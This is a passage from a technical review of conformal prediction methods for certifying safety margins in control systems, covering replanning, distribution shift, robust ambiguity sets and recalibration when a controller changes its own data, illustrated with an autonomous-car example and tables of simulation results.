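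This is easy for linear systems with random disturbances. The actual state is the planned state plus an error, and the controller applies feedback that pushes the error towards zero. The error then depends on the disturbances and the feedback but not on the plan. A team can record disturbances once, compute the errors they would cause, and use the resulting tube around any plan.

In *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-free Optimal Control of Linear Stochastic Systems*, Vlahakis, Lindemann and colleagues (2024) tested this on a simulated object whose acceleration the controller sets. They used 100 disturbance sequences of 100 steps to choose the feedback and another 100 to calibrate the tube, scoring each calibration sequence by its largest error and setting α = 5%. The state had to stay within a circle of radius 3.16, and the tube had a radius of 0.58. The state stayed within the circle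 for the whole run in 99.1% of 10,000 new runs. This exceeds 95% because many errors that leave the tube don't push the state out of the circle.

Vlahakis and colleagues contrast their 200 sequences with at least 274,479 for scenario optimisation, which requires the plan to satisfy the constraints for every sampled disturbance, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Scenario optimisation uses the same samples to choose a controller with many free parameters and to certify it, and it gives a stated confidence in that particular result. With the conformal tube, the controller is fixed beforehand, so only one number has to be calibrated, and the 95% guarantee is an average over calibration sets.

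Nonlinear systems are harder because the model's error can depend on where the system goes. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) scores each run by the largest error in the predicted rate of change of the state. It tightens the barrier condition by a margin equal to a bound on this error times the slope of the barrier function h. For tasks that aim to settle at a target, it tightens a similar condition for stability.

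| Simulated system | Aim | Length of run | α | Bound on model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Stability | 5 s | 10% | 0.196 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Safe distance | 5 s | 5% | 0.102 |
| Car steering around an obstacle | Avoid collision | 10 s | 10% | 0.554 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Stability | 5 s | 5% | 0.144 |

In the cruise-control test, a car with a target speed of 20 metres per second had to stay at least one second behind a car travelling at 15. It kept this distance in all 30 runs with the margin, but got too close without it. To hold a steady gap with the margin, the car needed only about 7 centimetres more than the required distance. But 30 safe runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, above the permitted 5%.

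The score counts model error in every direction, but for safety it would be enough to score each run by how much the model overestimates the rate of change of h. Exchangeability is a stronger assumption here than for linear systems, because a controller with a margin may steer the system into states where the model is less accurate.

### Longer runs, replanning and repeated use

A tube calibrated on 5-second runs gives no guarantee beyond the fifth second. A ten-minute drive contains 120 such periods. Limiting the total risk to 5% with a union bound leaves only 0.042% per period, which requires at least 2,399 calibration examples for each kind of period. Scoring complete ten-minute drives by their worst error requires only 19 drives, but they take longer to record and the margin reflects the worst moment of each. Neither option suits a system that runs continuously without separate episodes.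 Such a system needs a bound that adjusts during operation.

Replanning multiplies the number of predictions. If the car plans 2 seconds ahead, ten times a second, a 10-second episode contains 100 plans with 20 predictions each. A guarantee for the first plan does not cover the other 99. *When Environments Shift* (2026) proves that a replanning controller meets its constraints throughout the episode with the chosen probability if the prediction regions hold at all times at once and the planner finds a feasible plan at every step. The first condition can be met by defining an episode's score as the largest error in any of its 2,000 predictions. Conformal prediction alone does not ensure that a feasible plan exists.

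The guarantee can cover fewer steps, because the car carries out only the first action of each plan. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) therefore adds up the miss probabilities of the first steps only. Strawn and colleagues likewise divide α by the number of steps in the robot's mission. For 100 replans and a total of 5%, each first step may miss 0.05% of the time, which requires 1,999 calibration episodes. Using the worst first-step error in each episode as its score would again reduce this to 19. Errors at later steps still matter, because they can leave the car without a feasible plan even if every first step is accurate.

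*Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (Vogel, Carron and colleagues, 2025) solves both problems for linear systems, up to the calibrated length of the run. Each new plan starts from the state predicted by the previous plan, not the measured one. The measurement affects the feedback and the choice of plan, but the error develops exactly as it did in the calibration data, so replanning does not weaken the guarantee. If each plan must end in a suitable safe set, a feasible plan at the start ensures that one exists at every later step. The method also scales the errors without optimisation, using the average and spread of the errors at each step in separate data.

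Even when the guarantee holds for each episode, the risk of a miss accumulates over many episodes. If each episode has a 5% chance of a miss and the episodes are independent, the chance of at least one miss in ten episodes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Misses in episodes that share a margin are not quite independent, because the margin comes from a single calibration set. With 19 calibration episodes, the margin is the largest of their worst errors. At least one of ten new episodes exceeds it exactly when the largest of all 29 errors belongs to a new episode, which has a probability of 10/29, or 34%. The average miss rate is still one in twenty, so the misses are concentrated among teams whose calibration sets happened to produce small margins. A team whose margin has a true coverage of only 90% has a 65% chance of at least one miss in ten episodes.

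The remedy is to set α for the whole period of use. Limiting the risk to 5% over ten episodes means allowing 0.5% in each, which requires at least 199 calibration episodes. For 1,000 episodes, the limit per episode falls to 0.005% and the minimum rises to 19,999 calibration episodes.

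## Keeping the bound valid when the environment changes

All the margins so far assume that future drives resemble the calibration drives. The longer a car uses one margin, the less likely this is to remain true, and recording more drives under the old conditions does not help.

### Changed inputs and changed outcomes

Suppose the car starts to drive more at night. Its predictions on any given dark road are as accurate as before, but dark roads now make up a larger share of its driving. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Worn brakes change that relationship instead. The car meets the same roads and traffic, but the same command in the same situation now leaves it closer to the obstacle.

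*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) treats a change in the inputs differently from a change in the outcomes that follow from the same inputs. A team can detect more night driving by counting night drives, but it can't detect worn brakes from the inputs alone, because worn brakes change the outcomes while the inputs look the same. Ai and Ren therefore reweight the calibration data to match the new inputs and guard against the worst plausible change in outcomes.

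What counts as an input depends on what the car measures. If the model receives the thickness of the brake pads and the calibration data include worn pads, wear is just another change in the inputs. Many real changes combine both problems, such as the move from a simulator to the road, which Lindemann and colleagues give as an example of distribution shift.

### Reweighting the calibration data

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to correct for changed inputs. Each calibration example with inputs x gets the weight

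w(x) = frequency of x in operation / frequency of x in calibration

The method weights each calibration example by a likelihood ratio. It weights the new example by the same formula and treats its score as infinite, since that score is still unknown. The margin q is the smallest score for which the examples scoring at most q hold at least 1 − α of the total weight.

In the earlier ranking argument, each of the n + 1 examples was equally likely to be the new one. After a change in the inputs, each example's probability of being the new one is proportional to its weight. The new score is therefore at or below the weighted quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Treating the unknown score as infinite can only raise the margin.

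The car in the earlier example drove in rain for 10% of its calibration driving and had a common margin of 1.6 metres. If it moves to a city where it rains half the time, its coverage falls from 95% to 84%, although its model is no worse in either kind of weather. Rain is now five times as frequent as in calibration and dry weather 5/9 as frequent, so a rainy calibration example should count nine times as much as a dry one.

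Suppose 20 of the 199 calibration examples are from rain. If each rainy example has weight 9 and each dry one has weight 1, the rainy weights total 180 and the dry weights 179. If it is raining now, the new example adds another 9, for a total of 368. Scores above the margin may have at most 5% of this total weight, or 18.4. The new example's score is treated as infinite, so it uses 9 of the 18.4, which leaves room for one rainy example. If the largest scores are all from rain, the margin is therefore the second-largest rainy score, typically about 2.9 metres. With plenty of data it would be 2.7 metres.

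| Margin | Coverage, dry | Coverage, rain | Coverage when it rains half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m, unweighted | 98% | 70% | 84% |
| 2.7 m, reweighted | almost 100% | 90% | 95% |
| 1.3 m dry, 3.3 m rain, calibrated separately | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Reweighting restores average coverage but leaves coverage in rain at 90%. A team that has calibrated a separate bound for rain doesn't need weights, because each bound holds in its own weather regardless of how often it rains. Weights are more useful when the inputs vary continuously or there are too many groups to calibrate separately.

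They also make the bound less dependable, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes. A common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the car this gives 72 instead of 199, and even 72 is too high because the margin depends almost entirely on the 20 rainy examples. The standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets would be about 3 percentage points, twice what it would be without the shift.

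Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data to favour certain inputs and aimed for 90% coverage. Over 5,000 random splits, coverage averaged 82.2% with ordinary split conformal prediction, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights. They estimated the weights by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from operating inputs. If the classifier gives inputs x a probability p of coming from operation, the weight is p/(1 − p). Estimating the weights requires no outcomes. However, this was an easy test, because there were only five inputs and the shift exactly matched the form of one of their two classifiers.

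### When the weights are wrong

Ai and Ren bound the damage from bad estimates. If outcomes still follow from inputs as before, and both sets of weights are scaled to average 1 over the calibration distribution, coverage falls short of its target by at most

½ · average of |estimated weight − true weight|

Suppose the team expects rain 20% of the time but it rains 50% of the time. The team uses weights of 2 for rain and 0.89 for dry weather instead of the correct 5 and 0.56. The formula gives a possible coverage loss of 30 percentage points, which leaves a guarantee of 65%. With the example's error distributions, the margin would be just under 2 metres and the real coverage about 89%.

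*JAWS* (2022) states explicitly that the guarantee requires everything the car can meet in operation to have been possible in calibration. If snow never fell during calibration, its likelihood ratio is infinite and so is the correct margin, and no estimate can help. A condition that was very rare in calibration causes almost the same problem. If 2 of 199 examples are from snow and snow now makes up half of all driving, a snowy example should count about 99 times as much as any other. The new example then holds 20% of the total weight whenever it snows, so the 95% margin is infinite.

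The team can at least tell from an infinite margin that data are missing, but a common numerical fix can hide this. Tibshirani and colleagues kept the probabilities from one classifier between 0.01 and 0.99 because some would otherwise have been exactly 1, giving infinite weights. This caps every weight at 99. With 5,000 snow-free calibration examples of weight 1, a capped snowy example has only 2% of the total weight, so the method returns a finite margin for snow calculated entirely from snow-free roads.

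Weights also do not correct for worn brakes, because wear changes the errors but not the inputs that determine the weights. If wear adds half a metre to every error on dry roads, the 1.3-metre margin covers 85% of predictions instead of 95%. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that weighting also assumes the new conditions do not depend on the calibration data. The method therefore does not cover changes that result from switching the car to a new policy.

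### Allowing for the worst nearby distribution

When a team cannot predict exactly what will change, it can assume a limit on how much the distribution of scores will change and choose a margin that holds for every distribution within that limit. The set of permitted distributions is called an ambiguity set, or a ball with a given radius.

The simplest ball uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose this distance is at most ε. For any margin q, "the new score is at most q" is an event, so its probability in operation is at most ε lower than it was under calibration conditions. Averaging over calibration sets gives

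coverage in operation ≥ 1 − α − ε

To keep the original 1 − α guarantee, the team has to calibrate at a miss rate of α − ε. With α = 1%, this raises the minimum number of examples from 99 to 199 if ε = 0.5%, and to 999 if ε = 0.9%.

If ε is 2%, the ordinary 99% margin still covers at least 97% of cases, but no finite margin can guarantee 99%, because the assumption allows 2% of the scores to become arbitrarily large and the permitted miss rate is only 1%.

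Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use f-divergences, a family of measures based on how much more or less common each score becomes. For many of these, the worst case is easy to calculate, because the robust margin is just an ordinary quantile at a higher level. With the chi-squared divergence, defined as half the average squared difference between the likelihood ratio and 1, a margin at quantile level β covers at least

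β − √(2ρβ(1 − β))

of cases in any distribution within radius ρ. The loss shrinks to zero as β approaches 1, so enough data will always give a finite margin. But this relies on a strong assumption. A score that was impossible in calibration has to remain impossible, however large ρ is.

Wasserstein distances measure how far scores move. Under the strictest version, the ∞-Wasserstein distance, a ball with a radius of r lets no score move by more than r metres, so the team adds r to the margin. The table compares the three balls for the change in rainfall and for the worn brakes, assuming that the team has plenty of data and that each radius is just large enough to include the actual change.

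| | Rain rises from 10% to 50% | Brakes add 0.5 m to every error on dry roads |
|---|---|---|
| Margin needed for 95% coverage | 2.7 m | 1.8 m |
| Total variation | Radius 0.15, no finite margin | Radius 0.25, no finite margin |
| Chi-squared | Radius 0.18, margin 3.2 m | Radius 0.24, margin 2.1 m |
| ∞-Wasserstein | Radius 1.2 m, margin 2.8 m | Radius 0.5 m, margin 1.8 m |

Wasserstein distance looks best here because both changes move many scores by a moderate amount. It does badly when a few scores move a long way. If a new type of trailer makes the detector overestimate clearance by 60 metres in 0.5% of cases, the ∞-Wasserstein radius is about 60 metres but the total variation distance is only 0.005.

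*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) combines the two by allowing every score to move by up to a fixed distance and a small share of scores to move by any amount. For the car on dry roads, the team could allow 0.5 metres for wear and 1% of scores for surprises. It would then calibrate at a miss rate of 4% instead of 5% and add the 0.5 metres, for a margin of 1.9 metres.

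Using a ball around the whole distribution is needlessly conservative for changes that the team can measure. Ai and Ren show that the team can combine the methods by using weights to account for the new inputs, then raising the quantile level only to cover possible changes in outcomes.

### Only one tail matters

All these balls treat increases and decreases in the scores alike, but a one-sided bound fails only when scores rise above q. Suppose more vehicles ahead start turning off, so that 5% of the errors move from around zero to −30 metres. The total variation distance is 5% and the average error falls by 1.5 metres, but no additional scores exceed q.

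Suppose that 2% of the errors move from 1 metre to 3 metres and another 2% move from −1 metre to −3 metres. If q is 2 metres with a permitted miss rate of 1%, the actual miss rate triples to 3%. The average error stays the same, so a team that monitors only the average would not detect the change.

For a one-sided bound, ε can therefore be smaller than the total variation distance. It only needs to be the largest increase, over all thresholds t, in the probability that the score exceeds t. The derivation above still works because it only used events of that form. When the vehicles turn off, this one-sided distance is 0 and the total variation distance is 5%. In the other example, they are 2% and 4%.

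### Choosing the radius

Cauchois and colleagues choose the radius from differences within the calibration data. They look for large groups of similar situations in which the ordinary bound has poor coverage, and set the radius so that the robust bound would have covered those groups too. One version tries random directions in the input space, and another fits a regression to find the direction in which scores increase most. If the real change is larger than the radius, coverage declines gradually.

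They describe this method as heuristic. It would probably identify rain as a difficult group, but not snow or worn brakes if the calibration data contain neither. A team can instead estimate the radius from outcomes recorded under the new conditions. This helps mainly when there are only a few outcomes, because with more, the team could use them for calibration instead.

### Generating calibration data for current conditions

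A February 2026 study, *When Environments Shift*, reduces the radius by calibrating on data closer to current conditions. It assumes that a measurable quantity, such as traffic density, describes how the environment has changed. A diffusion model (a network that turns random noise into realistic samples) learns how prediction errors depend on that quantity. During operation, the controller measures the quantity, uses the model to generate synthetic errors for that value, and calibrates on them. The radius then has to cover only the difference between the synthetic and real errors.

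The test used simulated traffic in a two-lane corridor, where a car had to avoid two moving obstacles. Across ten environments, the obstacles headed for progressively different lateral positions. The diffusion model trained on five environments and had to interpolate for the other five. The measured quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed during a short initial period. The target was 90% coverage for all predictions in an episode at once.

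| Calibration | Allowance for remaining shift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data from one environment | None | Frequent collisions without replanning |
| Synthetic errors | None | Some collisions without replanning |
| Synthetic errors | Radius estimated from test data | Near-perfect safety, coverage on target |
| Synthetic errors | Radius from a theoretical limit on the diffusion model's error | Near-perfect safety, coverage on target |

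The collisions in the second row suggest that a further allowance is needed even when the synthetic data are realistic. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even when coverage was poor.

The argument for the theoretical radius has a gap. The theory limits the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is based on the average squared movement of the scores, but the margin is set as if this limit applied to the movement of every score. If 1% of the scores move by 5 metres and the rest stay put, the 2-Wasserstein distance is only 0.5 metres. With a radius of r, at most a share r²/t² of the scores can move by more than t. The controller could therefore correct the argument by adding t to the margin and calibrating at a miss rate lower by r²/t², as with the combined ball of Aolaritei and colleagues.

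Speed is another concern. Planning took about 42 milliseconds per step, and the total stayed below 500 milliseconds with 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples. The study describes this as fast enough for real-time use, but its simulated car acts every 125 milliseconds.

The method also depends on measuring a quantity that reflects how the environment has changed. Sideways speed did so in this simulation because the environments differed mainly in the direction the obstacles were moving, but it would not reveal a change such as worn brakes.

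### Monitoring safety in unfamiliar conditions

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, argue for predicting the safety outcome itself rather than raising an alarm whenever conditions look unfamiliar. In a simulated balancing task, their controller often coped with changes that made its trajectories very unlike the training data. Their monitor predicts the next five states of a vehicle, subtracts a required distance from the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle, and sounds an alarm if the result is below a margin. The score is one-sided (predicted minus actual), and the permitted miss rate is 10%.

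The tests used two simulated vehicles. The first was a small car that drove through corridors using 21 laser beams to measure distances, and the shift came from missing beams or added noise. The second was a racing car that was trained with one other vehicle on the track and then tested with up to five. Some versions of the monitor adjusted the margin online, and one also retrained the predictor on situations where it had made large errors. Each entry below gives the share of violations that the monitor predicted, followed by the share of alarms that were correct.

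| Monitor | Five beams missing | Strongest noise | Five other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a margin | 48%, 100% | 79%, 97% | 82%, 71% |
| Fixed conformal margin | 56%, 85% | 90%, 79% | 90%, 67% |
| Online margin | 56%, 92% | 96%, 61% | 97%, 54% |
| Online margin and retraining | 94%, 76% | 98%, 79% | 98%, 59% |

With five beams missing, the fixed margin covered 88% of predictions, close to the 90% target, but the monitor failed to predict 44% of the violations. The predictor made its worst errors at corners, so the misses were probably concentrated where the car was most likely to hit a wall. Adjusting the margin online did not help in that test, and nearly all the improvement came from retraining.

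Lin and colleagues also estimated the total variation distance between the calibration scores and those in operation.

| Condition | Estimated distance | Coverage implied by the distance | Observed coverage, fixed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five beams missing | 0.21 | at least 69% | 88% |
| Strongest noise | 0.24 | at least 66% | 72% |
| Five other vehicles | 0.45 | at least 45% | 64% |

The distances for missing beams and for noise are similar, but coverage fell much further with noise. Noise seems to have moved far more scores above the margin, which fits the argument about tails.

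All the estimated distances exceed 0.1, so no robust margin based on total variation could guarantee 90% coverage. Without any deliberate shift, the estimates were still 0.14 and 0.16, so Lin and colleagues conclude that even familiar data can't be assumed to stay within a permitted radius. But their calibration sets held only about 60 scores for the small car and 10 for the racing car, and an estimated distance between small samples is usually well above zero even if both come from the same distribution. The estimates therefore reflect the difficulty of estimating a radius as much as the size of the shifts.

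Their comparison with robust conformal prediction is unreliable. They report that the robust method's coverage was only 41% for the small car under normal conditions, compared with 92% for the ordinary method. With the same calibration scores, a robust margin can never be smaller than the ordinary one, so the robust method's coverage cannot be lower. An implementation error seems the most likely explanation.

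### Is a radius any better than exchangeability?

A sceptic could say that robust methods just replace one unverifiable assumption with another. Exchangeability between calibration and operation is doubtful, but so is the claim that the distance between them is at most 0.005, because nobody knows yet how far next winter's conditions will be from this summer's.

The usual reply is that a radius at least makes the assumption explicit. Assuming no shift amounts to choosing a radius of zero, so any positive radius is a weaker assumption. Engineers can test the chosen radius by fitting brakes worn to the service limit, dirtying the camera or driving on a wet track, and measuring how far the scores move. They can also calculate the largest radius at which the car can still drive usefully, and check whether any change they know of would exceed it.

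This reply is convincing for changes that someone has thought of, but for some of them a stress test makes the ball unnecessary. If the team can record enough drives with the most worn brakes it will allow, it can calibrate on those drives alone. The one-sided margin then also holds for less worn brakes, provided that less wear never makes large dangerous-side errors more common. Engineers can check that condition at a few levels of wear, and it is easier to defend than a numerical distance.

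Engineers can only guess the radius for changes that nobody has thought of, and a bad guess takes many drives to detect. If a shift raises the miss rate from 1% to 3%, 300 independent drives with one prediction checked in each would contain about nine misses instead of three, and the car would already have made those errors on the road. A small allowance for surprises is still better than none, but its size reflects the engineers' judgement rather than a statistical result.

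## Recalibrating when the controller changes its own data

Weather and worn brakes change a car's data, and the controller can too. The margin determines how the car drives and therefore which situations it meets. Those situations determine the prediction errors that the team used to calculate the margin.

Suppose a team calibrates on drives without a margin and gets a margin of 1.5 metres. With this margin, the car brakes more often. If the model predicts braking poorly, the errors are now larger than in the calibration data, and 1.5 metres is too small. Recalibrating on the new drives might give 2 metres, but the car would drive differently again with that margin.

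*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that keeps a safety radius around a pedestrian's predicted path. The radius affects how the car drives, and the pedestrian reacts to the car, so the radius also affects how far the pedestrian strays from the prediction.

A larger margin isn't always safer, because it can increase the errors it is meant to cover. The same group showed this with a simple algebraic counterexample.

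### A safe calibration that leads to an unsafe controller

The counterexample comes from Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*. The state is a single number x, which is safe when it is at least 0, and the controller chooses a command u. Writing x' for the rate of change of x, the model and the true system are

model: x' = u

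truth: x' = −(1 + x) · u

The model gets the sign of the command's effect wrong, since a positive u lowers x instead of raising it. The model error has magnitude (2 + x) · |u|.

In each calibration run, the starting value of x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the command is −0.3 for 2 seconds. This makes x rise throughout, so every run is safe. Each run's score is its largest model error, which ranges from 0.85 to 1.39 depending on the starting point. With α = 0.1, the calibrated margin is about 1.34.

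The team now builds a controller with this margin, using h = x as the barrier function and γ = 0.5. In continuous time, the tightened barrier condition is

u + 0.5x ≥ 1.34

Without the condition, the controller would apply u = −0.3, but for x between 0 and 1 the condition makes it apply u = 1.34 − 0.5x, which is positive. The true x then falls by at least 1.34 per second, and every run leaves the safe set within 0.75 seconds.

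The margin also fails in every run, because the model error is at least 2.5 from the start. The calibration runs used a weak command, and the error grows in proportion to the command. Increasing the margin doesn't help, because a controller with margin r chooses u = r at x = 0, so the error there is always 2r.

Errors that grow with the strength of the command are common. A car's tyres, for example, behave less predictably near the limit of their grip. A model that gets the direction of a command wrong is an extreme case, and an engineer might notice that the calibration errors were roughly three to five times as large as the command.

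The counterexample targets Hsu and Tsukamoto's method, which calibrates once and then puts the margin into the controller. Their theorem is still correct because it assumes that the new run's score is exchangeable with the calibration scores, but the counterexample shows how badly that assumption can fail once the margin affects the commands.

### Limiting how far the error can rise

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues repair the method by updating the margin in rounds. In each round, they run the controller a batch of times with the current margin r, score each run by its largest model error, and calculate a conformal bound q from the scores. This bound is valid for the controller that produced the runs, but changing the margin creates a different controller.

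The repair assumes a limit on how much this change can matter. If two runs start from the same state, one with margin r and the other with margin r_next, their scores differ by at most κ · |r_next − r|. The next margin therefore has to satisfy

r_next ≥ q + κ · |r_next − r|

Whenever a run's score would have been at most q under the old controller, it is then at most r_next under the new one. If κ is below 1, the smallest solution is

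- (q − κr) / (1 − κ) if q is at least r
- (q + κr) / (1 + κ) if q is less than r

Suppose κ = 0.2 and r = 1.0. If the runs give q = 1.2, the next margin is 1.25, slightly above q. If they give q = 0.8, the next margin is about 0.83, so the controller becomes less cautious, but the margin stays slightly above q.

If κ is 1 or more and q exceeds r, no margin satisfies the condition. This happens in the counterexample, where κ is at least 2. The method would not find a safe margin there, but it would reveal that there was a problem.

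The guarantee is calibration-conditional, meaning that with confidence 1 − δ, at least a fraction 1 − α of the next controller's runs have model errors that never exceed r_next. Those runs stay safe if they start safe and the controller can always meet the tightened barrier condition. The first controller has no such guarantee unless the team already knows a safe margin. The theory also assumes that the starting state is the only source of randomness, so it does not cover gusts of wind or unpredictable drivers.

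The confidence applies to each update separately. With 19 updates and δ = 5%, the probability that at least one update used a bad calibration set could be as high as 95%. A team that wants every controller in the series to be valid has to divide δ among the updates.

### Where κ comes from

κ depends on the Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics, the model and the policy, including how strongly the policy responds to the margin. A Lipschitz constant limits how quickly one quantity can change with another. Engineers rarely know these constants for the true dynamics, because the system is unknown.

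Even with known constants, κ can be very large for long runs. A small change in the command moves the state slightly, which changes the next command, and so on. The resulting limit contains the factor

e^(ΛT) − 1

where T is the length of the run and Λ measures how quickly two nearby trajectories can separate. With Λ = 1 per second, the factor is about 6 for a 2-second run, 147 for 5 seconds and 22,000 for 10 seconds.

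The theory shows that, apart from sampling error, the margins converge if κ is below 1/3. Their limit is a self-consistent margin, one that equals the intended quantile of the errors it produces. Each round multiplies the distance to this margin by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), plus sampling error, and this factor is below 1 only when κ is below 1/3. If the sampling error in q is at most C, the final distance is at most C/(1 − 3κ), or 10C when κ = 0.3. The guarantee for each update holds whether or not the margins converge.

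### Results in three simulations

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum, a robot crossing a maze of 17 round obstacles, and a quadcopter flying between columns. Coverage in the table is the share of final-round runs whose model error stayed within the margin, and the target was 90%.

| | Pendulum, margin | Pendulum, coverage | Maze, margin | Maze, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
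| Calibrated once | 0.5271 | 98% | 2.246 | 66.8% |
| Recalibrated each round, no allowance for the change of policy | 0.5272 | 99% | 2.336 | 87.2% |
| Recalibrated each round, with the allowance | 0.5282 | 100% | 2.380 | 99.8% |

The errors in the maze were so similar that a 2% larger margin raised coverage from 87.2% to 99.8%. But all three versions avoided every collision, while the collision rate without a margin was 73.8%. All three also stabilised the pendulum in every run, compared with 36% of runs without a margin. The simulations therefore show that the allowance restores coverage, but not that it prevents accidents.

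In the quadcopter test, the iterative method helped mainly by reducing caution. With the initial margin of 2, the quadcopter tried to fly around the whole course. Calibrating once reduced the margin to 0.671, but the quadcopter still got stuck between the columns. Large margins made it stop abruptly, which its model predicted badly, so the calibration data contained larger errors than smoother flight would have produced. The iterative method found a smaller margin that let the quadcopter reach the goal consistently while keeping the required distance.

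The values of κ were 0.8 for the pendulum, 0.3 for the maze and 0.6 for the quadcopter, so the convergence result applies only to the maze. The paper lists these values as parameters and does not derive them from Lipschitz constants. For the maze, the formula would give a value at least in the hundreds, because each run lasts 12 seconds and the basic steering rule alone makes Λ at least 0.6. The real sensitivity may be much lower than this worst case, but then the guarantee depends on an estimate of κ. The paper allows the sensitivity to be estimated from data, which somewhat lowers the confidence of the guarantee.

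The method also needs many runs. The pendulum test used 200 calibration runs in each of 10 rounds, the maze 200 in each of 20, and the quadcopter 300 in each of 10. The bound q comes from the simple formula for calibration-conditional coverage, which is more conservative than necessary. For the maze, with α = 10% and δ = 5%, the formula selects the 198th smallest of 200 scores, whereas the exact Beta calculation would allow the 188th. With α = 1%, the formula would require about 15,000 runs per round.

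*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the approach to teams of agents that affect one another's errors. It uses the same kind of sensitivity limit, so it also depends on a credible value for κ.

### Testing a frozen controller

Recalibrating after every update and using q as the next margin gives no guarantee for the controller in use, because q was computed from the previous controller's data. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2025) note that earlier work of this kind guaranteed safety only after convergence, which may never happen.

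A simpler solution is to stop updating. The team chooses a margin, builds the controller, freezes it and records fresh runs. If 59 independent runs contain no error above the margin, the team can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%. This test requires no value for κ. If it fails, the team has to change the margin and record new runs. Repeated attempts increase the chance of passing by luck, so a team that allows itself five attempts should require 99% confidence in each, which takes 90 runs per attempt.

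The test runs use a controller without a guarantee, which is acceptable in a simulator or on a closed track but not among pedestrians. The iterative method is more useful when every controller has to be safe before its first run.

### Relaxing a safe threshold step by step

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, study predictions that influence the outcomes they predict, such as credit scores that applicants try to improve. Their method starts from a threshold so strict that it causes no loss and relaxes it in steps. After each step it collects new data, and it accepts the next threshold only if

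average loss + sampling allowance + τ · (size of the step) ≤ α

The average loss is what the new threshold would have caused on the latest data. The last term allows for people's reaction to the change, so τ must be at least as large as the true sensitivity of the losses. If it is, with probability 1 − δ every threshold along the way keeps the expected loss within α, and the final one isn't much stricter than necessary. This guarantee covers all the updates jointly, which is stronger than a separate guarantee for each one.

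For the car, the starting point would be a margin so large that the car stands still. This is easy to certify, but reducing the margin safely takes a lot of data. In the credit-scoring simulation, Li and colleagues used 2,000 examples per round to keep the loss below 30%. At that sample size, with a permitted error probability of 0.1% per round, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sampling allowance of 4.4 percentage points, so a target of 1% would be impossible. Reducing the allowance to half a point would take about 150,000 examples per round. A version that limits the average of the worst 10% of losses used 10,000 examples, because only 6.4% of borrowers had serious repayment problems and the rest provided no information about large losses.

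### Reweighting data from a safe policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, collect no data from the new policy. They start with a safe policy and a new, optimised one, both of which choose actions at random with known probabilities. They don't know how the world will respond to an action, but they know how much more often the new policy would choose it than the safe one, so they can use this ratio to reweight the safe policy's data.

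The method mixes the two policies by capping the optimised policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's probability, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. It starts with a small β and raises it while the weighted risk stays within α.

Suppose the safe policy brakes 90% of the time and holds speed 10% of the time, while the optimised policy brakes 20% of the time and holds speed 80% of the time. With β = 2, holding speed is capped at 20%. Braking stays at 20%, which is below its cap, so rescaling gives a policy that does each half the time. Holding speed is then five times as common as in the safe data.

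If the safe data contain 1,000 decisions, and four of the 100 decisions to hold speed violated the safety limit, the estimated risk of the mixed policy is 2%. Allowing for the unknown next outcome raises this to about 2.5%. A designer who accepts a 2.5% risk can therefore use a β of about 2, but not the fully optimised policy.

The guarantee limits the expected loss to α plus a term that depends on how much β changes when one calibration example changes. It holds on average over calibration sets. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) aims for a guarantee about the particular policy deployed, but that guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data.

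In a simulated search for biological sequences, more than 80% of the uncontrolled policy's proposals became infeasible. Conformal policy control kept this rate under control, and moderate limits on it slightly improved the search by wasting fewer evaluations. Prinster and colleagues did not test the method on a moving vehicle or robot, where two of its assumptions would be harder to meet. A planner that always picks the same action in a given situation has no useful probability ratios. Actions also affect later situations, so the ratios multiply over a run. Twenty decisions with a ratio of 1.5 each give a weight of more than 3,000, which would force the method back towards the safe policy.

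| Method | Data | What the team must know | Main source of extra caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a frozen controller | 59 runs for a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence | How to run an uncertified controller without harm | A margin that no test run may exceed |
| Iterative margin | At least 600 runs per round for the same target | A limit on how much the errors respond to the margin | The allowance κ and a loose formula for q |
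| Performative risk control | Often thousands of examples per round | A safe start and a limit on how much losses respond | The allowance τ and the sampling allowance |
| Conformal policy control | None from the new policy | A safe policy and the probabilities of all actions | Large weights on actions that the safe policy rarely takes |

### Why planners tend to choose over-predictions

Prinster and colleagues warn against estimating the risk of many policies and picking the most aggressive one that looks safe, because this favours policies whose risk was underestimated. The same bias can arise within a single planning step, even when the policy never changes.

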